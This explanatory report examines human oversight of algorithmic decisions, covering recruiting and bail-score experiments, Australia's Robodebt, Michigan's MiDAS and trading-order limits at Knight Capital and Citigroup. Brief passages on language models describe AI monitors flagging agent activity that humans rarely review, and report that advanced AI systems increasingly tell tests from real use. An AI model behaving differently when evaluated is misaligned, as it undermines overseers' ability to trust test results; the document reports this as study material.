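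| Help from AI | Correct decisions | Score including confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| AI that is almost always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The recruiters clearly spent more time on each application when they had the worse AI, but the evidence that they made better decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Recruiters with the worse AI scored higher on the second measure, which gives more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

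Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He points out that the instructions also said the better system had performed "very well" and the worse one "well", so this wording, rather than the accuracy figures, may have changed the recruiters' behaviour. His stronger objection is that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, and the recruiters' corrections lowered that by about ten percentage points. Even the recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overrode it often enough to get 15% of decisions wrong.

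A firm would get the most accurate decisions in this task by using the better AI without the recruiters. That is only an option when the task is pure prediction and someone has measured the AI's accuracy on similar cases. Dell'Acqua also didn't vary how readable the systems were, so the experiment can't show whether a visible formula would have led to better corrections.

### A less accurate but more useful partner

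A less accurate model might also work better with a human checker if more of its mistakes are in the cases it marks as uncertain. Suppose model A gets 90 cases in 100 right and model B gets 88. Each marks 20 cases as uncertain, and a person then checks those without error. Five of A's ten mistakes are among the checked cases, so five remain. Eleven of B's twelve mistakes are among them, so only one remains.

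Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried to train models for this kind of teamwork. In their main test, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and having a person check the answer deducts half a point. The person is always right after checking and always trusts the model's confidence score. At 75% confidence, accepting the answer earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average, the same as checking, so the person accepts any answer above 75%.

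They then trained models to earn as many points as possible for the team. On records of about 21,000 hospital stays, a simple model that predicted deaths became slightly less accurate (87.7% instead of 88.1%), while the team's expected points rose from 0.69 to 0.76 per case. But expected points take the model's confidence into account. The points that the team would actually have earned fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

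The points actually earned fell on all four real datasets, with both types of model tested. On the reoffending data and one of the two credit datasets, they fell to exactly 0.5, which is what the person would earn by checking every case. Training had apparently produced models there whose confidence was never high enough for the person to accept their answers. The example of models A and B shows why the principle is sound, but these results give an institution little reason to choose a less accurate model. The study also had no human participants, and real users would sometimes make mistakes when checking.

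### The Dane County trial

Between 2017 and 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the free points score described earlier. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, which in effect randomised whether the judge saw the score. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which lets someone go without paying, and cash bail, which the person has to deposit with the court to go free. The judge also had information the score doesn't use, and could ignore the recommendation that came with the score.

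Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge agreed with the score's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
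| Judge was stricter than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The score therefore changed some decisions, but hardly changed how often the judge set bail. The researchers could not directly measure whether the decisions got better because, as in the New York bail study, nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 600 receive a signature bond and behave well when the judge works alone, compared with 620 when the judge has the score. The judge with the score must then have set needless bail for 20 fewer people.

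Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score brought no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, whether the outcome was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. It also didn't clearly make the judge better at choosing when to depart from the score. The best rule they found, showing the score only for people with several high risk ratings, would have reduced wrong decisions by just one percentage point.

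They also estimated that the court would have set bail for more people who didn't need it if it had followed the score automatically. For missed court dates, the judge working alone did better than the score as long as a needless bail order counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judge did better even if needless bail counted only about a third as much as a violent offence. They also gave the facts used by the PSA to Llama 3, a language model, and its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions too.

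The trial compared a readable score with no score, so it can't show whether an opaque score would have done worse. It does show that a judge given a score simple enough to add up by hand can decide no better than without it. The reanalysis used interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the full trial. The original analysis also covers only one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes, and another judge might use the score better or worse. That paper uses simulated judges to study how their reactions to a score could bias the results of such a trial.

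### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments let officials use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that take this approach. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials can override the algorithm, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight, usually without defining it. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do what these policies require. Algorithms are attractive because they predict better than people, yet the policies rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which may be harder than making the prediction themselves.

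Green also argues that such policies do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as it didn't determine the sentence. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

He also thinks that oversight shifts blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

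Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

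The Dane County results partly counter Green's argument. The judge did not use the score well, but would still have set less needless bail than the score alone, so oversight was better than full automation. Green himself cites a Pennsylvania study in which staff overrode many of a child-welfare score's errors. He also overstates the apartment experiments when he treats them as evidence that transparency makes people worse at finding errors. The effect was absent in one experiment and disappeared with a simple warning in another.

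Collins would conclude the opposite from the same kind of evidence and remove people from simple prediction tasks. Green's scheme would permit this when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. They would disagree more about bail, where a judge has to weigh the risk against the harm of jailing someone. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test than his claim about human performance. It rests on a few cases, and nobody can observe whether a court or police force would have rejected the system if the law hadn't let it promise oversight.

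### Overseeing language models

Most of these experiments used systems that were about as accurate as the people checking them. In the beer-review experiment, people and the model did better together partly because they made different mistakes. That gain may shrink as models improve and leave people fewer mistakes to correct. The mistakes that remain may also be hard to anticipate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they do well on some difficult tasks and fail at some that seem easier. A reviewer who checks only the difficult cases would miss errors in those that seem easy.

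The findings about attention are more likely to last, since they depend more on people than on the model. But people at AI companies now see very little of what AI agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week, and that people review about 50 of them. That is one in 2,000 flagged records, and at most about one in a million of all records. Other AI systems therefore do nearly all the monitoring, and people can judge only what those systems pass on. The paper also cites one company's warning that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

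### Checking the whole model

The same apartment experiments offer good evidence that readable models help with a different kind of oversight, predicting where a model will fail. The researchers could see from their own formula that it put a high value on each extra bathroom, regardless of the rest of the apartment. They used this to design the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, knowing the formula would fail on it. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model.

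An auditor who checks a whole model can catch errors that an officer reviewing one case at a time may miss. Suppose a typing error in our lender's scorecard gives 3 points for one missed payment instead of 30. An officer who sees a series of applicants with low scores may find nothing strange about any of them. An auditor who reads the table sees that one missed payment earns fewer points than two, which earn 10. Correcting that number fixes the error for every later applicant. An audit can also find gaps in a rule that no single case would reveal, as with the rule list that treated 19-year-old men and women so differently.

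Auditors can use results from real cases to improve a readable model while keeping it readable. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the Dane County data to look for scoring rules that are as transparent as the PSA's but would lead to better decisions.

An auditor can test an opaque model, for example by adding bathrooms to an apartment and watching the predicted price. But the auditor has to think of the right test, and a model with hundreds of inputs allows too many combinations to try them all. A point table gives the same answer in a test as in real use, but Bengio and colleagues report that advanced AI systems increasingly distinguish the two, so a good test result may not show how they will behave later.

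Reading the whole scorecard won't help Ben, though, because the scorecard is correct and the mistake is in his file. The loan officer may have no reason to doubt the missed payment recorded there. Ben knows he paid, so he could notice the mistake if the lender showed his points to him as well as to the officer.

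## Simple automated rules that caused harm

Two government systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, used rules simple enough for a clerk to apply with a calculator. Robodebt demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people with no legal basis, and MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Both systems had little capability but a great deal of authority, because the software could demand money based on a mismatch in the records without anyone reviewing the case.

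### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. It billed people who couldn't explain it or didn't reply.

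Mia, a hypothetical claimant, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages the A$26,000 on her tax record over the year's 26 fortnights, so it counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. It bills her for the other A$450, which comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. A 10% penalty raises the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

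If Mia's employer had told the tax office when her job ended, the software would have spread her pay over only the months she worked and given the right answer. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year, according to the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that they got help when they had no income.

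During a class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging income. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court declared debts based on averaging invalid unless the government had other evidence that the person earned a steady income. The government promised to refund the money and cancel the debts, and paid another A$112 million to settle the case.

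In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The settlement also covers some relatives of people whose deaths the debts contributed to. The last payments are expected by the end of July 2028, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Bill Shorten, a later minister, read out the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme had instead cost a net A$565 million. The second settlement could nearly double that cost.

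### The warnings

The Royal Commission found that officials had received legal warnings before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy, and Human Services ran the system.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law | The proposal sent to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
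| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, told the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme in the media |
| During the scheme | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | Human Services followed their directions in those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income |
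| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that the law didn't permit averaging | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that one woman's debt had no basis in law | Human Services recalculated her debt as zero and sought advice from the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone couldn't support a debt | The government stopped raising debts this way in November |

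### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to decide fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When an employer's wage records didn't match a person's claim, the program sent the person a questionnaire. It had no way to assess intent, but it automatically classed a case as intentional fraud if the person failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same if the person chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said that they hadn't meant to mislead the agency.

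The agency posted a questionnaire to Patti Jo Cahoo's online account in May 2014, almost a year after her benefits ended. She says she didn't see it, though she admits she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency used MiDAS to find her guilty of fraud and demanded US$7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of US$28,380. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, the program could take their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

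Some of the mismatches may have come from the same mistake as in Australia. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly income evenly over every week, including weeks when they truthfully reported earning nothing. The state's own review partly supports them, because it found cases in which a person hadn't earned any of the quarterly wages their employer reported in the weeks they claimed benefits.

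### How often MiDAS was wrong

The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state first reviewed 22,427 of the roughly 53,600 cases MiDAS had decided automatically, and found that 93% of those reviewed were wrong. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the full review, which covered people who had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed.

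| Who handled the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid someone who hadn't intended to commit fraud, so these figures don't mean that 70% of the cases involved people who owed nothing. Someone who had received US$1,000 too much by mistake should have repaid US$1,000, but a fraud finding could add a penalty of US$4,000.

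Investigators got nearly half of their cases wrong. Their error rate may have been lower than the computer's because they made better decisions, or because the agency sent them different cases. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that staff who decided fraud cases used the same decision trees as the program. An official who has to treat a failure to respond as fraud can't correct that rule by reading the file more carefully.

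### How the Michigan lawsuits ended

The first federal lawsuit ended in an agreement that barred the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency from resuming fraud findings made by computer alone, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches found by a computer. The agency also began refunding US$20.8 million.

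Cahoo and others sued for damages in federal court, but in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) an appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants hadn't shown a breach of clearly established law. In a separate state case, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could receive money damages (Michigan Public, 2022), and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off automatic fraud findings. About 3,000 people share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The agency had first estimated that the system affected more than 40,000, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

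### The missing safeguards

Both systems lacked the same five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| A valid rule | Used average income where the law required actual income | Treated silence as proof of intent |
| A check before action | Officials no longer asked employers for details, so people had to disprove the debt | The program could find fraud and start collecting without a person |
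| Notice | Letters went to old addresses, and bills didn't explain the calculation | Questionnaires didn't warn that silence would count as fraud |
| An effective appeal | The tribunal could cancel a debt, but the department went on using the rule | Many people learned of the finding after the 30 days had passed |
| A limit on volume | 20,000 notices a week, compared with about 20,000 reviews a year before | More than 53,000 automatic fraud cases in under two years |

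Human Services knew from a 2015 pilot that only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter, so it could expect to average the incomes of most of the others without hearing from them. By late January 2017, 76% of the people the online system had dealt with had debts based on averaged income. In Michigan, a consulting firm had advised the agency to let the program recommend decisions and have an examiner review them, but the agency chose full automation.

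Limiting the number of cases would have reduced the harm even if nobody had understood the rule. If Human Services had kept to 20,000 cases a year, Robodebt could have affected about 87,000 people over its four years and four months, a fifth of the actual number.

An unusually high number of fraud findings can also be a warning sign. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM, a small-business association. According to a later opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's director eventually switched off automatic fraud findings because staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A sudden jump in fraud findings is as easy to notice with a neural network as with a readable model.

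### Being auditable and being audited

Robodebt's simplicity helped people prove that it was wrong. Someone with a year of payslips could show the mistake with a little arithmetic, without seeing the code. The Australian Council of Social Service identified the problem within about three months of the full launch in September 2016. One legal argument covered all the averaged debts, because the same faulty step had produced them. With an opaque model, claimants might have had to dispute thousands of different calculations.

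The scheme still continued for almost three more years. The rule was simple, but Human Services hadn't told people how it calculated their debts, so each person had to work it out from the bill. Many had also thrown away their payslips, because the department had told people on its website to keep them for only six months.

Even when a rule is auditable, someone still has to check it, ask the right question and have the power to act on the answer. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, audited Robodebt's rules and concluded that they matched the law. He had asked to see earlier legal advice, and Social Services eventually gave him the 2014 warning but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the proposal to deal with the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official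 had intentionally misled him and that another had misled colleagues preparing the original Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people. The Royal Commission found the department's explanation unconvincing even on its face, so the Ombudsman also showed poor judgement in accepting it. Ministers then used his report to defend the scheme for two more years.

The tribunal members asked the right question and answered it correctly, but only in individual cases. Human Services didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants couldn't easily learn about them.

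Michigan officials refused to say how or why MiDAS had made its mistakes, according to GovTech, and outsiders had to piece together an account from appeal decisions and internal records. The system's logs later proved useful in court. An agency witness said an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's fraud cases, but the log had the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside each change of status. The changes came within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Those records had existed since 2013 and 2014, but Mendyk couldn't use them until a lawsuit forced the agency to produce them.

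This weakens the earlier cost comparison's assumption that a failure of the lender's readable scorecard would cost only $3 million because staff would soon find and fix it. If managers ignored the staff and the loss reached $30 million, as with the opaque model, the scorecard would cost $1.8 million a year instead of $1.26 million. The more capable model, at $1.6 million, would then be the better choice.

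### Whether the technology was to blame

A common reply is that people failed and the machines worked as programmed. RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina, who blames poor human judgement about what the machine could do. Much of the evidence supports her. Human Services used averaging in a manual version of the scheme in 2015, before the online system existed. In 2021 the Federal Court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, but documents later released by the Royal Commission supported claims that some officials knew or didn't care.

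The main problem was that both agencies acted without enough evidence, and a more capable model wouldn't have solved that either. Nobody can work out Mia's pay for each fortnight from a single yearly total, and no model can tell from an unanswered questionnaire whether someone meant to lie. A better model might have helped the agencies choose which cases to investigate first, but someone would still have had to investigate them.

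Bad law and bad management produced the Robodebt rule, but they don't explain the scale of the harm, which came from automation applying the rule to hundreds of thousands of people. Before Robodebt, officials used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average reflected their real income. They also reviewed only the files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. The expected savings depended on removing most of this work, and only software could send 20,000 notices a week without officials doing it.

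AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that hand-written programs usually behave more predictably than those trained on data, but that Robodebt still reflected the political attitudes of the people behind it. The case for simple systems is weaker if the main danger is an unlawful rule that managers want to keep, because making the rule readable then helps only when someone outside the agency can force them to drop it.

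The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their automated rules so independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The government promised to consider an audit body and a new legal framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, expects such reforms to protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes. He had worked within the earlier safeguards as a member of the appeals tribunal, and his article criticising averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice that nobody acted on.

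## Hard limits on trading orders

Stockbrokers cap the orders they send to exchanges, much like the volume limit that Robodebt and MiDAS lacked. Most of these checks are simple comparisons, such as whether an order is worth more than $10 million. The SEC, the American markets regulator, gives an example of the danger in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). A faulty program that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

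### From the trader to the exchange

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell 200,000 shares that trade at $20 each, so the order is worth $4 million. A trader types it into an order management system, or a program sends it there. An execution algorithm then splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders, so that the sale doesn't push the price down too far. Finally, a router sends the child orders to one or more exchanges. The broker can add checks at each step. With invented limits, they might look like this:

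| Check | Limit | This order | A mistake it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | $10 million | $4 million | An extra zero in the number of shares |
| Price | Within 5% of the market price | $19.90 | Typing $1.99 |
| Share of the stock's average daily volume | 25% | 20% | Choosing a rarely traded stock by accident |
| Customer's total for the day | $50 million | $34 million, including earlier orders | A program that keeps repeating an order |
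| Messages per second | 100 | 2 | A program stuck in a loop |

The checks on value, price and daily volume can apply to one order at a time, while the other two add up many orders. In the SEC's example, each order is worth $6,000 and would easily pass the value check, but the $50 million daily limit would stop the program after about eight seconds.

A firm also needs a way to immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet led to a trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires this "kill functionality". It can't reverse completed trades, which is a matter for the exchange. If the broker has already sold 150,000 of the fund's shares by mistake, cancelling the order prevents only the sale of the remaining 50,000.

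### What the rules require

In the United States, these checks fall under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which brokers have had to follow since July 2011. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, which was called "naked" access. The rule ended this by requiring brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes, before they reach the exchange. The broker must also have direct and exclusive control of the checks, with some exceptions for customers that are brokers themselves, so a hedge fund can't loosen the limits on its own algorithm. Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

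European rules list the checks in more detail. They require limits on price, order value, order size, the number of messages, and how often a strategy can repeat itself automatically. The British version of the same rules, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to test those arrangements every year. Both the American and the European rules let each firm set the numbers.

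ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says that traders shouldn't be able to get around a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Hard limits are compulsory for firms that use trading algorithms. Soft limits are optional but strongly recommended, and ESMA suggests requiring an active step to dismiss them, such as retyping the order.

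### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million on trades it made in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened.

Knight was installing new software on the eight servers of its order router. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so customer orders with that setting started Power Peg when they reached the missed server.

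Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the customer's order was filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

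Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Starting at about 8 a.m., 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the morning's average rate, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed that amount in less than a second. But Knight hadn't linked the limit to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it didn't stop the orders. The monitoring program didn't show the limit, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

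Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused orders to start Power Peg on those servers too.

The market access rule was already in force. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied, but they had mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that those controls worked. That approach couldn't show them what was missing.

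### Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

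The trader checked the total, but the field for it had lost its source of market data and was using a price of −1. It showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value. As in the experiments on automation bias, the trader seems to have stopped looking for a mistake once the computer gave a plausible answer.

A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, with only 18 lines visible at once. The trader could override all the soft limits with one click, without scrolling down, and did so. One of these limits applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and was only that the system couldn't find the total value. A final confirmation box did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

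| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits stopped some orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected more | 7 | $7 billion |
| The system suspended others after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest remained available to sell | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The two British regulators give different figures for how much got through. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which is responsible for the financial soundness of large firms, gives $196 billion. The FCA's announcement of the fine gives $189 billion. The $7 billion difference consists of orders that passed the limits at entry but that the algorithmic trading system then rejected.

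The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice. The trader cancelled the order after about 14 minutes, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

Staff monitoring for such problems didn't catch it. The usual team was on leave, and its replacement didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the suspension alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

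Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such limit until eleven days after the mistake, when it added one, also at $4 billion.

### Why a crude check can work

A rough limit on the basket's total value would have been enough. Any limit between $58 million and $444 billion would have allowed the order the trader wanted and stopped the one the trader created. It would have worked without anyone knowing why the number was wrong or which trading strategy the basket was part of.

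The same is true of Knight. The SEC suggests that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those that entered it. The router traded an average of almost 1.9 million shares for each small customer order, so even a loose comparison would have revealed the fault. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded the customers' orders as complete, but that information never reached the router.

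A hard limit lets a firm stop trading before it looks for the cause of a problem. Knight's technicians tried to find the cause first, and their wrong diagnosis made the problem worse. A limit on total trading works the same way whether the orders come from a three-line rule or a neural network, while a readable model helps only people who understand it.

Hard limits matter more as firms use AI to decide what to trade. ESMA says that some firms now use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, and that ordinary trading programs often act on these signals without a person intervening. It tells firms to consider the risks of these signals when setting their limits. But a limit can't show whether the signals are any good. An AI system that buys the wrong shares in normal amounts will pass every check, and could lose a little money every day for months.

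### Where the limits fail

A hard limit can be too high to help. Citigroup's London desk had a limit of $2 billion on each stock, but the average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion. Citigroup later cut this limit to $250 million. Even under the lower limit, 291 orders, the number that passed the original limits, could have added up to as much as $73 billion, so the desk would still have needed a limit on the whole basket.

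The $4 billion limit on the basket also allows expensive mistakes. A trader who typed one extra zero would create a basket worth $580 million, which is well under the limit. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion would pass too, though it is nearly three times what Citigroup actually sold. The firm can't set the limit just above $58 million, because some large trades are genuine. The client's trade that morning was worth about $1.1 billion. Soft limits are useful in this range, where an unusual order might be right, as long as people read the warnings. According to the PRA, a trader on the same desk said after an earlier mistake in 2020 that traders often saw the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. They had probably become used to closing it.

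Limits can also go out of date. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. The FCA found that the original 5% threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

Many small orders can add up to a large loss without any of them exceeding a limit. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would have been useless. For this reason, ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders.

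Other failures come from gaps between systems. Knight had a price limit on its router, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss. Citigroup had a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume for orders that went directly to exchanges, but not for those that went through its algorithms. The FCA says the same limit would have cancelled every order in the mistaken basket. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that still leave certain types of order out of their checks, and others that rely on several separate systems without adding up the results.

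Firms may also fix only the fault that caused the last loss. Ten months before its trading collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one desk accidentally used test data to produce real price quotes. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

Someone can switch off a hard limit by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup's staff removed some checks from its router because another system already made them. A software bug also disabled the router's checks on duplicate orders, price and volume. In May, the router generated more than a million child orders from a single client order, at about 600 a second. The monitoring staff got no warning because the check that should have warned them was off.

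Traders may also be able to freely change a limit that they can't override, which makes it a soft limit in practice. The PRA reports that Citigroup's traders changed the maximum trade size in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, but the traders didn't know they needed approval.

Some evidence suggests that firms have improved. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate checks at all of them. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that failed couldn't leave the firm. But at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well.

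### What the limits cost

A hard limit sometimes stops a good trade, and stopping only part of a trade can create a new risk. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank to Citigroup, which had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

Citigroup's staff saw that the purchase had been rejected and split it into two smaller orders, but only one of them, for 2 million shares, reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. They didn't notice that the sale had also been rejected until after the auction. The purchase pushed the price up with no sale to balance it, and the price fell back the next morning. Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A switch that cancels all orders could do similar damage if someone used it when only half of a paired trade was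 complete.

Firms can avoid some of these costs. After the 2018 loss, Citigroup programmed its system to check orders against each exchange's limits before sending them. FINRA recommends a procedure for approving temporary increases to a limit and restoring the old limit afterwards. ESMA expects firms to count how often their limits block orders. If a firm also recorded how many of those orders were genuine and what the delays cost, it could estimate the cost of the limit directly.

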